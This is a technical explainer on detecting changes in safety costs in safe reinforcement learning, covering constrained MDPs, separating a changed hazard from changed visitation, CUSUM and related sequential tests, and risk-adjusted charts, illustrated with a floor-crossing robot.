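# Detecting changes in safety costs and hazards in nonstationary safe reinforcement learning

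## What it means for a safety cost to change

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm. The agent must keep this cost within a limit while it pursues reward. The usual applications are robotics, driving and medical treatment.

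Much of the theory assumes that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same chances of the same results. This rarely stays true outside a simulator, because tyres wear, floors get wet and patients age. If the agent then starts to cause more harm, its actions may have become more dangerous, or it may be taking dangerous actions more often even though each action is as dangerous as before. The right response depends on which of these has happened, and a count of accidents is not enough to tell them apart.

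### The constrained Markov decision process

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the environment is in some state s (for example, a robot is at a corridor with a wet floor), and the agent takes an action a (cross or go around) and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are called the dynamics, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected total reward.

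A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit L. The agent now looks for the best policy among those that respect the limit:

maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ L

where both sums run over the steps the agent takes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint. A limit on expected cumulative cost is one of the most popular; stricter versions demand that every single step stay under a threshold. For an agent that works without a natural end point, it is convenient to replace the total by a long-run average per step, so that L becomes a rate, such as three falls per hundred crossings.

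The cost function gives the harm of an action in a state, regardless of how often the agent takes that action. Costs can be in any unit, and a hazard function is the special case in which c(s, a) is the probability that a harmful event follows action a in state s. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a very similar function. Its agent is told only whether an action was safe (1) or unsafe (0), and logistic regression models the expected signal for each state and action. The hazard is one minus that expected signal. Binary feedback matters for detection because a single crossing of a wet floor shows whether the agent fell, but not how probable a fall was.

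*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a standard reference for the field, defines costs on the state, the action and the next state together, as do many other papers. Averaging over the next state turns such a cost into a c(s, a), but the average then depends on the dynamics. If "fallen" is a state, with a cost of 1 for entering it, the hazard of crossing a wet floor is a transition probability, and a more slippery floor changes both p and c(s, a). Whether or not the cost depends on the next state, the danger of an action remains distinct from how often the agent takes it.

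### Splitting the expected cost

Let d(s, a) be the fraction of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. This is the visitation distribution. The expected cost per step is then

C = Σ d(s, a) c(s, a)

summed over all pairs of state and action. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this form to turn a CMDP into a linear program, in which the visit fractions are the unknowns and the constraint reads C ≤ L. The dynamics enter in one place only, a balance equation:

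Σ d(s′, a) = Σ d(s, a) p(s′ | s, a)

The left side of the balance equation sums over actions, and the right side sums over all state-action pairs. The agent must arrive in each state as often as it acts there. The policy π determines how visits to a state divide among the actions, so a change in p or π changes d. The function c does not appear in the equation, and C can double while c stays the same.

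Provodin and colleagues also assume that the agent knows c from the start and must learn only the dynamics. They justify this by arguing that costs are statistically easier to learn than dynamics. That seems fair when the cost function is fixed, but an agent whose cost function can change cannot rely on this assumption.

Now take a delivery robot that crosses wet and dry floors. It falls on 4% of wet crossings and 1% of dry ones. If it uses both equally, its overall rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%. Two different events can push that figure to 3.7%:

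- 90% of crossings become wet, and the rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.7%.
- Use stays at half and half, but the wet-floor hazard rises to 6.4%, and the rate is 0.5 × 6.4% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.7%.

Only the rise to 6.4% is a change in the hazard function. Suppose the operator's limit is 3%. Under the old hazards, the robot could make up to two-thirds of its crossings on wet floors, but under the new one it can make only about 37% of them there. A planner that still uses the old 4% would allow two-thirds, which now gives a true rate of 4.6%. If the planner instead raises its hazard estimate when the floors have only been wet more often, the robot will avoid wet routes that it could safely have used.

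The overall rate can also stay the same when a hazard changes. If the wet-floor hazard rises to 6.4% while the share of crossings on wet floors drops to about 28%, the robot still falls on 2.5% of its crossings.

Research on data streams makes a similar distinction. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) separates virtual drift, a change in how often each kind of input X occurs, from real drift, a change in the probability of an outcome y given X. If X is the pair of state and action and y records whether the robot fell, virtual drift is a change in d and real drift is a change in the hazard function. Virtual drift can be detected without outcomes, but detecting real drift typically requires them. For example, a moisture sensor can detect that more crossings are wet, but detecting that wet floors have become more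 dangerous requires data on falls. The parallel is limited because Cerqueira and colleagues study classifiers and shuffle their data to remove patterns over time, whereas a robot's crossings happen in sequence and depend on its choices.

### Cost function, limit, dynamics, reward

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines a general CMDP in which the dynamics, reward, cost function and cost limit can each differ from one task to the next.

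A change in the dynamics alone can break a constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) observes that a policy may meet its constraints in the simulator and violate them in the real environment because the two differ. In two of the benchmarks that Coursey and colleagues built, a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant lose limbs and regain them, with a switch every million steps, while the cost function stays the same. The cheetah always incurs a cost of one unit when it runs faster than 3.2096 metres per second.

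A change in the reward alters neither p nor c and affects the fall rate only by changing the robot's behaviour. If the operator starts to reward speed, and the quickest route runs through a wet loading bay, the robot will learn to go that way. The third benchmark from Coursey and colleagues varies the reward as a robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and shuts a drawer in turn. The cost is always the tilt of a coffee mug in the arm's way. An agent that is still learning can also change which states it visits, even when nothing outside it has changed.

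A change in the limit is usually the easy case, since somebody sets the limit and can announce it. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) gives the agent the limit for every episode but reveals the safety function only at the states and actions the agent visits. Its safety function is a utility that must stay above a floor, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Whether a change is in the limit or in the cost function depends partly on how the designer writes the constraint. The survey by Wachi and colleagues treats a speed limit that changes during a drive as a moving threshold on a fixed cost function. In the cheetah benchmark, the permitted speed is part of the cost function, so lowering it would change c.

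Several of these often change together. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, models this with a context, a possibly hidden variable that determines the current dynamics, rewards and costs. The broad goal, such as avoiding collisions, may stay the same while the specific rule, such as the following distance in dense traffic, has to change.

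Demographers have long had a way to separate the causes in such mixed cases. A country's death rate can rise because people of each age die more often or because the population has grown older. Evelyn Kitagawa separated the difference between two rates into these two parts in 1955 (Paglino, *Estimating group-specific contributions to differences between demographic measures*). Vaupel and Canudas Romo call them the direct and compositional components in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*. Suppose the robot's wet share rises from 50% to 70% and its wet-floor hazard from 4% to 5%, while its dry-floor hazard stays at 1%. The overall rate rises from 2.5% to 3.8%, or by 1.3 points. If each change is weighted by the average of the old and new values of the other factor, the higher hazard accounts for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points and the greater use of wet floors for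 0.2 × (4.5 − 1) = 0.7. This calculation assumes that the rates are known. An agent has only estimates of them, so it needs statistical tests to separate the causes.

### Change-points and drift

Coursey and colleagues assume that the agent knows when the task changes, because they want to study learning rather than detection. Without that assumption, the change must be detected from the data.

A change-point is a moment when the process generating the data changes abruptly. For example, the cleaners switch to a slicker floor polish on Tuesday, and the wet-floor hazard jumps from 4% to 6.4%. Drift is a gradual change. Cerqueira and colleagues describe a change by its start and end, and define its width as the distance between them, which is zero for an abrupt change. They also distinguish two kinds of gradual change. In one, old and new conditions coexist until the new ones take over, as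 when the polish reaches one corridor after another. In the other, a single condition evolves continuously, as when the robot's tyres wear down.

The distinction between abrupt and gradual change matters less in some theory than it does for detection. Ding and Lavaei measure change by a variation budget, the total of all the changes from each episode to the next, with separate budgets for dynamics, rewards and safety utilities. A jump of 2.4 points in one day and a rise of 0.04 points a day for sixty days use the same amount of budget. Their result covers a changing safety function directly, but the agent needs to know the budgets, or upper bounds on them, in advance. For a detector, the two cases are very different because the jump puts the whole difference into the data at once, while the slow rise shows very little on most days.

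### False alarms, delay and missed changes

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, define a false alarm as a declaration of change before any change has occurred. When nothing is known about when the change is likely to happen, the usual measure is the mean time to a false alarm, and its reciprocal is the false alarm rate. Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. A missed change is one that the detector doesn't report by a deadline chosen for the application.

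A crude detector for the robot shows how these pull against each other. Count the falls in each block of 100 wet crossings, and raise an alarm if the count reaches a bar. At the old hazard of 4% one expects four falls, at the new hazard of 6.4% between six and seven. If falls are independent and the change comes at the start of a block, the binomial distribution gives these figures:

| Alarm at | Mean wet crossings to a false alarm | Mean delay in wet crossings | Changes missed after 300 wet crossings |
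|---|---|---|---|
| 6 falls or more | about 470 | about 160 | 5% |
| 9 falls or more | about 5,300 | about 530 | 53% |

Better tests, such as CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of the evidence and needs no fixed blocks, reduce this trade-off but don't remove it. In an illustration from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the mean of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, and a test that is optimal for its model takes around 500 observations to detect the shift. The definitions apply unchanged to safety costs, but the numbers don't, because the example uses a generic signal.

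A false alarm here does more than waste an engineer's time, because each alarm revises a constraint. A false report that the wet-floor hazard has risen to 6.4% would cut the permitted share of wet crossings from two-thirds to 37%, and the robot would take long, unnecessary detours. Cerqueira and colleagues add that frequent false alarms erode trust in the detector. Falsely reporting a lower hazard is worse. If an alarm wrongly reported that the hazard had dropped to 2%, the 3% limit would let the robot use wet floors for every crossing, and it would fall on 4% of them.

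At the raised hazard, every 100 wet crossings bring 2.4 more falls than before, so the mean delays in the table lead to about four extra falls at the lower threshold and about thirteen at the higher one. How long a delay lasts depends on the sampling rate. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which lasts two months with daily samples and one second at 60 samples per second. The danger continues after the alarm until the agent changes its behaviour. Tomashevskiy counts a revised constraint that takes effect too late as a separate failure from an obsolete constraint.

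A missed change leaves the outdated constraint in place. The robot keeps falling at a rate of 3.7%, above the 3% limit, while a planner that still uses the old hazard calculates 2.5% and makes no correction. The deadline for detecting a change can hide this problem. For slow changes, Cerqueira and colleagues measure the deadline from the end of the drift, which is sensible for comparing detectors but lenient for safety. If worn tyres raise the wet-floor hazard steadily from 4% to 6.4% over sixty days, and use is split evenly between wet and dry floors, the robot passes the 3% limit on day 25, but an alarm on day 60 would still count as on time.

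## How sequential tests detect a changed hazard

The block count in the robot example starts over with each block, so a run of falls that spans two blocks may never raise an alarm. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), proposed by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, instead carries forward evidence from earlier observations. Most later work on detecting changes builds on it.

### How CUSUM adds up evidence

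Take the dry floors, where the robot falls on 1% of crossings, and suppose the operator wants to know if this hazard rises to 2%. Each dry crossing is one step. After each step, the test compares how probable the outcome was under the two hazards. A fall is twice as probable at 2% as at 1%, while a safe crossing is very slightly less probable. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, L:

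L = ln(0.02 / 0.01) = +0.693 after a fall

L = ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.0102 after a safe crossing

About 68 safe crossings offset the score from one fall. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the same two scoring formulas for any yes-or-no outcome.

While the hazard is still 1%, the average score is 0.01 × 0.693 − 0.99 × 0.0102 = −0.0031 per step. At 2% it is +0.0039. A plain running total would therefore sink for as long as nothing changed, and after a change it would have to climb all the way back. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total go below zero:

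W = max(0, W + L)

W starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. *Beyond boundaries*, Bartroff and Tartakovsky's (2024) review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, shows that this reset is equivalent to trying every possible start time for the change and keeping the one that best fits the data.

This sum responds only to a rise in the hazard, so the surgical chart runs a second sum alongside it to detect a fall. The two sums can have different thresholds, so the operator can require more evidence before relaxing a constraint than before tightening it.

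### The shortest possible delay

Since the designer rarely knows when a change will come, Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a test by its worst case:

minimise the worst-case mean delay, subject to a false alarm rate of at most α

Lorden's measure takes the worst case over both the time of the change and the observations before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is that W is zero when the hazard changes. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a less strict measure, which takes the worst change time but averages over the histories that have not yet led to an alarm. According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), Lorden's measure fits changes whose timing may depend on the observations, and Pollak's fits changes with an independent cause. Lorden's would therefore apply if the cleaners switched polish because the robot had been falling, and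 Pollak's if the manufacturer changed the recipe for unrelated reasons.

The best achievable delay depends on how different the two distributions are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution f₁ from the old one f₀:

D = Σ f₁(x) ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. This is just the average score per step after the change. An alarm needs W to climb to h, and W climbs by about D per step, so the delay should be about h/D. Lorden proved that the threshold h = |ln α| is always high enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below α. This gives the standard approximation:

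delay ≈ |ln α| / D

Lorden also proved that, as α goes to zero, no test can have a worst-case delay shorter than this by any fixed percentage. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that, under the same assumptions, CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for every α, not only as α goes to zero, if the threshold makes the mean time to a false alarm exactly 1/α. In 1998 Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound to Pollak's measure and to many kinds of dependent data.

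The Shiryaev–Roberts test is a close alternative to CUSUM. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all the times the change could have started, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that CUSUM detects a change sooner if it occurs early in monitoring, while Shiryaev–Roberts is faster if it occurs late. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) suggests that a test could improve on CUSUM if changes can happen only at known times, for example if cleaners polish the floors only on Sunday nights.

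The theorems hold for any stream of observations that meets their assumptions, so they apply directly to a record of falls, with no need to adapt a result about rewards.

### Why rare harm takes so long to detect

Suppose the operator will accept one false alarm per 10,000 dry crossings on average, so α = 1/10,000 and |ln α| = 9.21. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

D = 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.01386 − 0.00995 = 0.00391

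delay ≈ 9.21 / 0.00391 ≈ 2,350 steps

At the new hazard, 2,350 steps bring about 47 falls, some 24 more than the old hazard would have brought. For a drop from 2% to 1%:

D = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) = −0.00693 + 0.01005 = 0.00312

delay ≈ 9.21 / 0.00312 ≈ 2,950 steps

An improvement shows up as fewer falls than expected under the old hazard. The robot falls about 30 times in those 2,950 steps, compared with an expected 59.

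The divergence is small because most steps are safe under either hazard and give almost no evidence about which one is true. A fall is informative, but at a 2% hazard it happens about once in 50 steps, and the safe steps in between cancel most of its score. When a small hazard doubles, D is about 0.39 times the old hazard, so harm that is a hundred times rarer yields a hundred times less information per step. If the designer still allows one false alarm per 100 falls, the delay becomes a hundred times longer in steps but stays the same in falls. The size of the jump matters much more. For a rise from 1% to 10%, the divergence is 0.144 and the formula gives a delay of about 64 steps, or six falls.

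These delays are longer than necessary because the threshold |ln α| is higher than it needs to be for events this rare. It guarantees a mean of at least 10,000 steps to a false alarm, but a closer calculation, which allows for the resets and for the size of the last jump past the threshold, puts the actual mean at around 4 million. If the operator wants a mean of 10,000, a threshold of about 3.35 is enough for the rise, and the mean delay shrinks to roughly 670 steps, or 13 falls. For the drop from 2% to 1%, it shrinks to roughly 900 steps. The formula describes the limit of extremely rare false alarms, and one every 10,000 steps is far from that limit when D is 0.004. The formula is still a good guide to what makes detection slow, but a designer should set the threshold by simulation or exact calculation.

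The same calculation allows a comparison between CUSUM and the block count on wet floors, where the hazard rose from 4% to 6.4%. When both tests average 5,300 crossings before a false alarm, CUSUM takes about 400 crossings to detect the rise and the block count takes about 530.

### When the new hazard is unknown

The operator has to choose the 2% in advance, and the actual hazard after the change may be different. With the scores above, the average score is positive only if the hazard exceeds 1.44%. If the hazard rose from 1% to 1.4%, harm would increase by 40%, but W would keep drifting back to zero. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection*, analyse CUSUM with scores that are not the true log-likelihood ratio. Under conditions that include a negative mean score before the change and a positive one after it, the delay is close to the threshold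 divided by the mean score after the change.

An error in the estimate of the old hazard can be just as damaging. Ten falls in 1,000 dry crossings give an estimated hazard of 1%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. If the true hazard was 1.5% all along, W drifts upward from the start and the detector soon reports a change that never happened.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test deals with an unknown new hazard by estimating it. For every possible start date, it takes the fraction of falls since that date as the new hazard, computes the score, and keeps the highest. Suppose the robot has fallen on 8 of its last 200 dry crossings. The GLR test uses the observed 4% and gets 8 × ln 4 + 192 × ln(0.96/0.99) = 5.2, while the scores designed for 2% add up to only 3.6. Choosing the best-fitting hazard also raises the scores of chance runs of falls, so the threshold has to be higher.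 Lorden showed for a broad family of distributions, which includes yes-or-no outcomes, that this adds relatively little to the delay when α is very small. If the new value is at least a set distance from the old one, the delay is still about |ln α|/D, with D computed for the true new value.

The GLR test must recheck every possible start date at each step, so the work per step grows with the length of the record. Engineers often limit the test to a recent window, but Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. A window of 500 steps would suit a jump to 10%, but for a doubling from 1% to 2% it contains on average only 500 × 0.0039 ≈ 2 units of evidence, less than either threshold above.

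There are cheaper alternatives:

- A mixture test averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible hazards, with weights that the designer picks in advance.
- An adaptive test scores each observation with an estimate made from the earlier observations only. Lorden and Pollak developed such tests in the 2000s, and they need much less computing than the GLR test.

*CGR-CUSUM*, a method for monitoring failures after medical procedures, estimates the ratio of the new hazard to the old one by maximum likelihood, so the hospital does not have to guess it. However, the estimate takes time to converge, so the chart may detect a change more slowly than an ordinary CUSUM whose designer guessed the ratio correctly.

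Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters*, address the case where both distributions are unknown. They use the delay formula in reverse, to estimate roughly how long ago the change would have happened if an ideal test raised an alarm now. The algorithm then gives recent observations more weight in estimating the new distribution and older ones more weight in estimating the old. The computation per step stays constant. They tested the algorithm on synthetic data, and they acknowledge that the basic version performs poorly for extreme values of α and needs practical fixes. A hazard of 1% adds a further difficulty, because the recent observations may include only a dozen falls.

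### Priors, dependent data and gradual change

When the operator has an idea of how often changes occur, they can use Albert Shiryaev's rule from the early 1960s. It assumes a fixed probability ρ that the change happens at any given step, if it has not happened yet. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the change has already happened, and the test raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold. If the robot's detector puts the probability at 10% and the robot falls, the odds double and the probability rises to 18%. A safe crossing lowers the odds by 1%.

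Shiryaev's rule has the shortest mean delay of all tests with the same probability of a false alarm before the change. For small α, its delay is about |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|), where α now bounds that probability rather than a rate. The term |ln(1 − ρ)| is usually negligible, but not when harm is rare. If floors change once in 1,000 crossings on average, the term is 0.001, a quarter of D (0.0039), and it cuts the delay by a fifth. A wrong prior would also matter more in this case.

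In reinforcement learning the observations are not independent, and the remedy is to score each one by its probability given what came before. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, write the score as

L = ln[ p₁(s′, r | s, a) / p₀(s′, r | s, a) ]

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new probabilities of the next state and the reward. The recursion and the threshold stay the same. Lai's theory gives the delay as |ln α|/I, where I is the long-run average score per step after the change. Two assumptions deserve attention here. The average score has to settle down, which is doubtful while an agent is still changing its policy, and the theorem takes both models as known, whereas the agent that Alegre and colleagues built learns them from data.

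Their score covers rewards and dynamics but not costs. To apply it to a hazard, one would replace the reward r with the record of falls. The information per step would be an average over the state-action pairs the agent visits. For example, if wet crossings make up a tenth of all steps, a change in the wet-floor hazard takes ten times as many steps to detect as it would if every step were a wet crossing.

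The theory fits gradual change less well because the optimality results assume a jump. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* describes tests for a process that passes through several temporary phases before it settles. One of them, dynamic CUSUM, considers every possible start time and every possible length for each phase, yet can still be updated step by step. Such a test could treat tyre wear as a series of small jumps, but the designer would have to specify them. An ordinary CUSUM responds late to gradual change. If the dry-floor hazard rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 10,000 crossings, the average score stays negative until the hazard passes 1.44%, after about 4,400 crossings.

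### False alarms per step and false alarms ever

A CUSUM test with a mean of 10,000 steps to a false alarm will still eventually raise false alarms. The waiting time is roughly exponential, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 10,000 steps is about 63%. An operator who revises a safety constraint after every alarm might prefer a test with at most a 5% chance of *ever* raising a false alarm.

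Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of a false alarm even when the operator checks after every crossing. One such test works like a bet that starts with one unit of money. The money doubles at every fall and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 at every safe crossing. If the hazard is still 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1. The bet is therefore fair, and because the money never goes negative, it is a test martingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. If the operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An e-process is a more general version whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, even when the old distribution is only partly known.

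This guarantee makes detection slow if the change comes late, because the logarithm of the money is a running total that, unlike CUSUM's, never resets. If the hazard doubles at the outset, the total has to rise to ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 770 steps. If the hazard doubles after 10,000 steps, the total has by then fallen to about −31, and the rise to 3.0 takes about 8,700 steps. CUSUM's reset keeps the delay short whenever the change comes, but it also makes false alarms certain in the long run.

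Lorden's proof connects the two guarantees. Suppose a test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm. If a new copy of the test starts at every step and the alarm sounds when any copy raises one, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α, and the mean delay is no longer than that of a single copy started at the moment of the change. CUSUM is this procedure applied to the bet above.

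Shin and colleagues use the same construction with e-processes. They start a new e-process at every step, and their "e-detector" is either the sum of these processes or the largest of them. If the alarm is set to go off when the e-detector reaches 1/α, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps. This guarantee is exact, not just asymptotic, and the data need not be independent or follow any particular distribution. One of their examples tracks the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points. With a threshold set for a mean of at least 1,000 games to a false alarm, the detector reported an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. The method should also suit safety costs that are bounded but not yes-or-no, such as the tilt of a mug.

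A detector can have a long mean time to a false alarm and still be likely to raise one early. For example, a detector could toss a coin at the first step, raise an alarm on heads, and on tails wait until step 20,000. Its mean time to a false alarm is 10,000 steps, but half the time it revises the constraint at the first step for no reason. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors cannot behave this way. If the threshold is b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b, so with b = 10,000 it is at most 5% over the first 500 steps. The bound also holds, with the expected length in place of t, when the operator decides during the run how long to monitor. Conversely, every alarm rule that meets this broader condition is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. In one variant, the allowance for false alarms grows with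 the number of samples collected rather than with time. This would suit the robot, because a week without wet crossings should not use up any of the allowance for wet floors.

### Learning when to stop

Outside the simple models, the optimal alarm rule is usually too complex to compute. An alternative is to learn a rule with reinforcement learning. The detector becomes an agent with two actions, continue and stop, and is penalized for each step its alarm comes after the change and for each step it comes before. Cooper and Meyn chose a per-step penalty for early alarms, instead of a fixed penalty per false alarm, because an alarm shortly before a real change does little damage.

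The agent cannot see whether the change has happened, so it needs a summary of the evidence, and W is a natural choice. Cooper and Meyn (2024) tried two learning methods using W. The first adjusted the alarm rule directly by gradient descent, but the gradient estimates were so noisy that learning could take very long runs. The second was Q-learning, which estimates the future cost of each action. The plain version performed poorly, but a variant called Zap Q-learning was far more reliable.

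Cooper and Meyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, then proved that such Q-learning converges under certain conditions. The main new condition is that the cost estimates for stopping and for continuing must not share parameters, and the paper gives an example where learning diverges when they do. In simulations, the learned rules performed nearly as well as the best rules of the same form. Some rules that used several CUSUM sums at once outperformed even the best threshold on a single sum. That is promising for an unknown hazard, since one sum could be tuned to detect a rise to 1.5% and another a rise to 5%.

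The experiments used generic signals, not safety costs. Training also needs a simulator in which the time of the change is known. The theory guarantees that learning converges to a rule, but it does not limit how often that rule raises a false alarm, whereas the threshold |ln α| does.

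## Telling a changed cost function from other changes

A CUSUM test on the robot's total falls can detect that falls have become more frequent, but no test on that record alone can identify the cause.

### Why total cost cannot name the cause

In the earlier example, the fall rate reaches 3.7% either because 90% of crossings become wet or because the wet-floor hazard rises to 6.4%. If crossings are independent, both changes produce sequences of falls and safe crossings with the same distribution, so a detector that sees only these sequences can't tell the changes apart, however long the record is.

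Tests on total reward also can't distinguish a change in the rewards from a change in the dynamics. For example, *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests for changes in the Q-function, the expected future reward of each action, which can change with either.

The ambiguity disappears once the record shows which floor the robot crossed, because only a higher hazard raises the share of wet crossings that end in a fall. The test should therefore condition on state and action, and its hypothesis of "no change" is

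P(y | s, a) is the same as before, for every s and a

where y is the observed cost. This hypothesis places no restriction on how often the agent visits each pair, so the visitation distribution is free to change.

### A stream for each state and action

The most direct design gives each state-action pair its own tests. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes an environment that suits this design. Every pair has its own reward distribution and its own distribution over next states, and both can change at unknown times. DARLING, another algorithm for changing environments, also monitors rewards and transitions in separate streams. To extend the design to safety, one would add a third stream with the cost of each visit. An alarm in that stream alone would then point to the cost function:

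| Event | Reward stream | Transition stream | Cost stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain makes more corridors wet | same | changes | same |
| The operator pays more for speed | changes | same | same |
| The robot learns a quicker route | same | same | same |
| Cleaners use a slicker polish | same | same | changes |

The total fall rate can rise in all four cases. If the designer has made "fallen" a state, the slicker polish also changes the transition stream, and the probability of entering that state needs a separate test. The 2023 paper also assumes that changes don't depend on what the agent did earlier. A robot whose tyres polish the floor as it drives would violate that assumption.

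Running many tests produces more false alarms. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) considers K streams that each deliver an observation at every step, as a fleet of K robots would. Its simplest procedure runs a CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts test on each stream and requires a likelihood ratio K times larger than for a single stream. This raises the CUSUM threshold from |ln β| to |ln β| + ln K and keeps the expected number of false reports to at most β times the expected length of monitoring. In one simulation, 100 streams run for up to 400 steps with an error limit of 5%, so β = 0.05/400 = 1/8,000 and the log threshold is 13.6, compared with 9.0 for a single stream.

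Another version of the procedure lowers the threshold to |ln β| + ln(K/r) when r streams pass it together, and limits the expected share of false reports instead of their number. This version would be useful when a new polish affects many robots at once. Identifying the affected streams still takes more evidence than detecting that something has changed. A global alarm can combine weak evidence from the whole fleet, but if the robots are independent, only robot 7's own falls can show that robot 7 is affected.

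A single robot needs less correction because each crossing adds to only one cost stream. If each stream raises a false alarm once per 10,000 of its own visits on average, 100 streams together raise about one false alarm per 10,000 crossings.

The guarantee requires that, before a change, the expected likelihood ratio of each new observation is at most 1 given everything seen so far in all streams. The streams don't have to be independent. The condition still holds when an agent chooses its routes in response to earlier falls, provided the old hazard is known and the chance of a fall depends only on the current state and action. The guarantee therefore applies to costs as well, although the experiments used generic signals.

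The main difficulty is a shortage of data. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds, and set to average 10,000 wet crossings between false alarms, needs roughly 490 wet crossings to detect the rise from 4% to 6.4%. Detecting the same rise at a single state-action pair that the robot visits once in 100 steps would take about 49,000 steps. If the state includes continuous measurements such as speed and moisture, the robot never visits exactly the same pair twice.

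### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

A risk-adjusted CUSUM pools all the visits into one sum but judges each outcome against its own predicted hazard. Steiner and colleagues developed it for heart surgery, where patients differ greatly in risk, and Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, gives the formula. The designer picks an odds ratio R to detect. If the predicted hazard is p, multiplying its odds by R turns it into Rp / (1 − p + Rp). The log-likelihood ratio of the new hazard to the old one is then

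score = y log R − log(1 − p + Rp)

where y is 1 after a fall and 0 after a safe crossing. The score goes into the usual CUSUM recursion.

With R = 2, the chart is set to detect a rise in the probability of a fall from 4% to 7.7% on wet floors and from 1% to 2% on dry ones. A fall adds 0.654 to the chart's total on a wet floor and 0.683 on a dry one. A safe crossing subtracts 0.039 on a wet floor and 0.010 on a dry one. A robot that takes more wet routes will have more falls, but its safe wet crossings also subtract more.

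An unadjusted chart uses the overall rate of 2.5% as p for every crossing. The table compares its mean score per crossing with that of the adjusted chart, and with that of an adjusted chart that skips dry crossings:

| Situation | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Adjusted, wet floors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| Wet crossings rise to 90% | +0.001 | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Wet-floor hazard rises to 6.4% | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.003 |
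| Hazard rises to 6.4%, wet crossings drop to 28% | −0.007 | −0.001 | +0.001 |

For example, when wet crossings rise to 90% but no hazard changes, the unadjusted chart changes by an average of 0.037 × 0.693 − 0.0247 = +0.001 per crossing, so it drifts upwards and will give a false alarm. If its threshold gave a mean of 10,000 crossings before a false alarm on the old routes, that mean drops to roughly 1,000. The adjusted chart falls by an average of 0.011 per crossing, as it should when no hazard has changed, and rises by 0.001 per crossing when the wet-floor hazard itself increases.

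The bottom row shows a weakness of pooling. The pooled chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds on every floor, so unchanged dry floors count as evidence against a change. When only 28% of crossings are on wet floors, the evidence from dry floors outweighs the evidence from wet ones and the pooled chart drifts down, while the wet-floor chart still detects the rise. When half the crossings are on wet floors, the pooled and wet-floor charts take about equally long to detect it, at just under 1,000 crossings. This comparison assumes that the dry floors also have their own chart and that the two separate charts together have the same false alarm rate as the pooled one.

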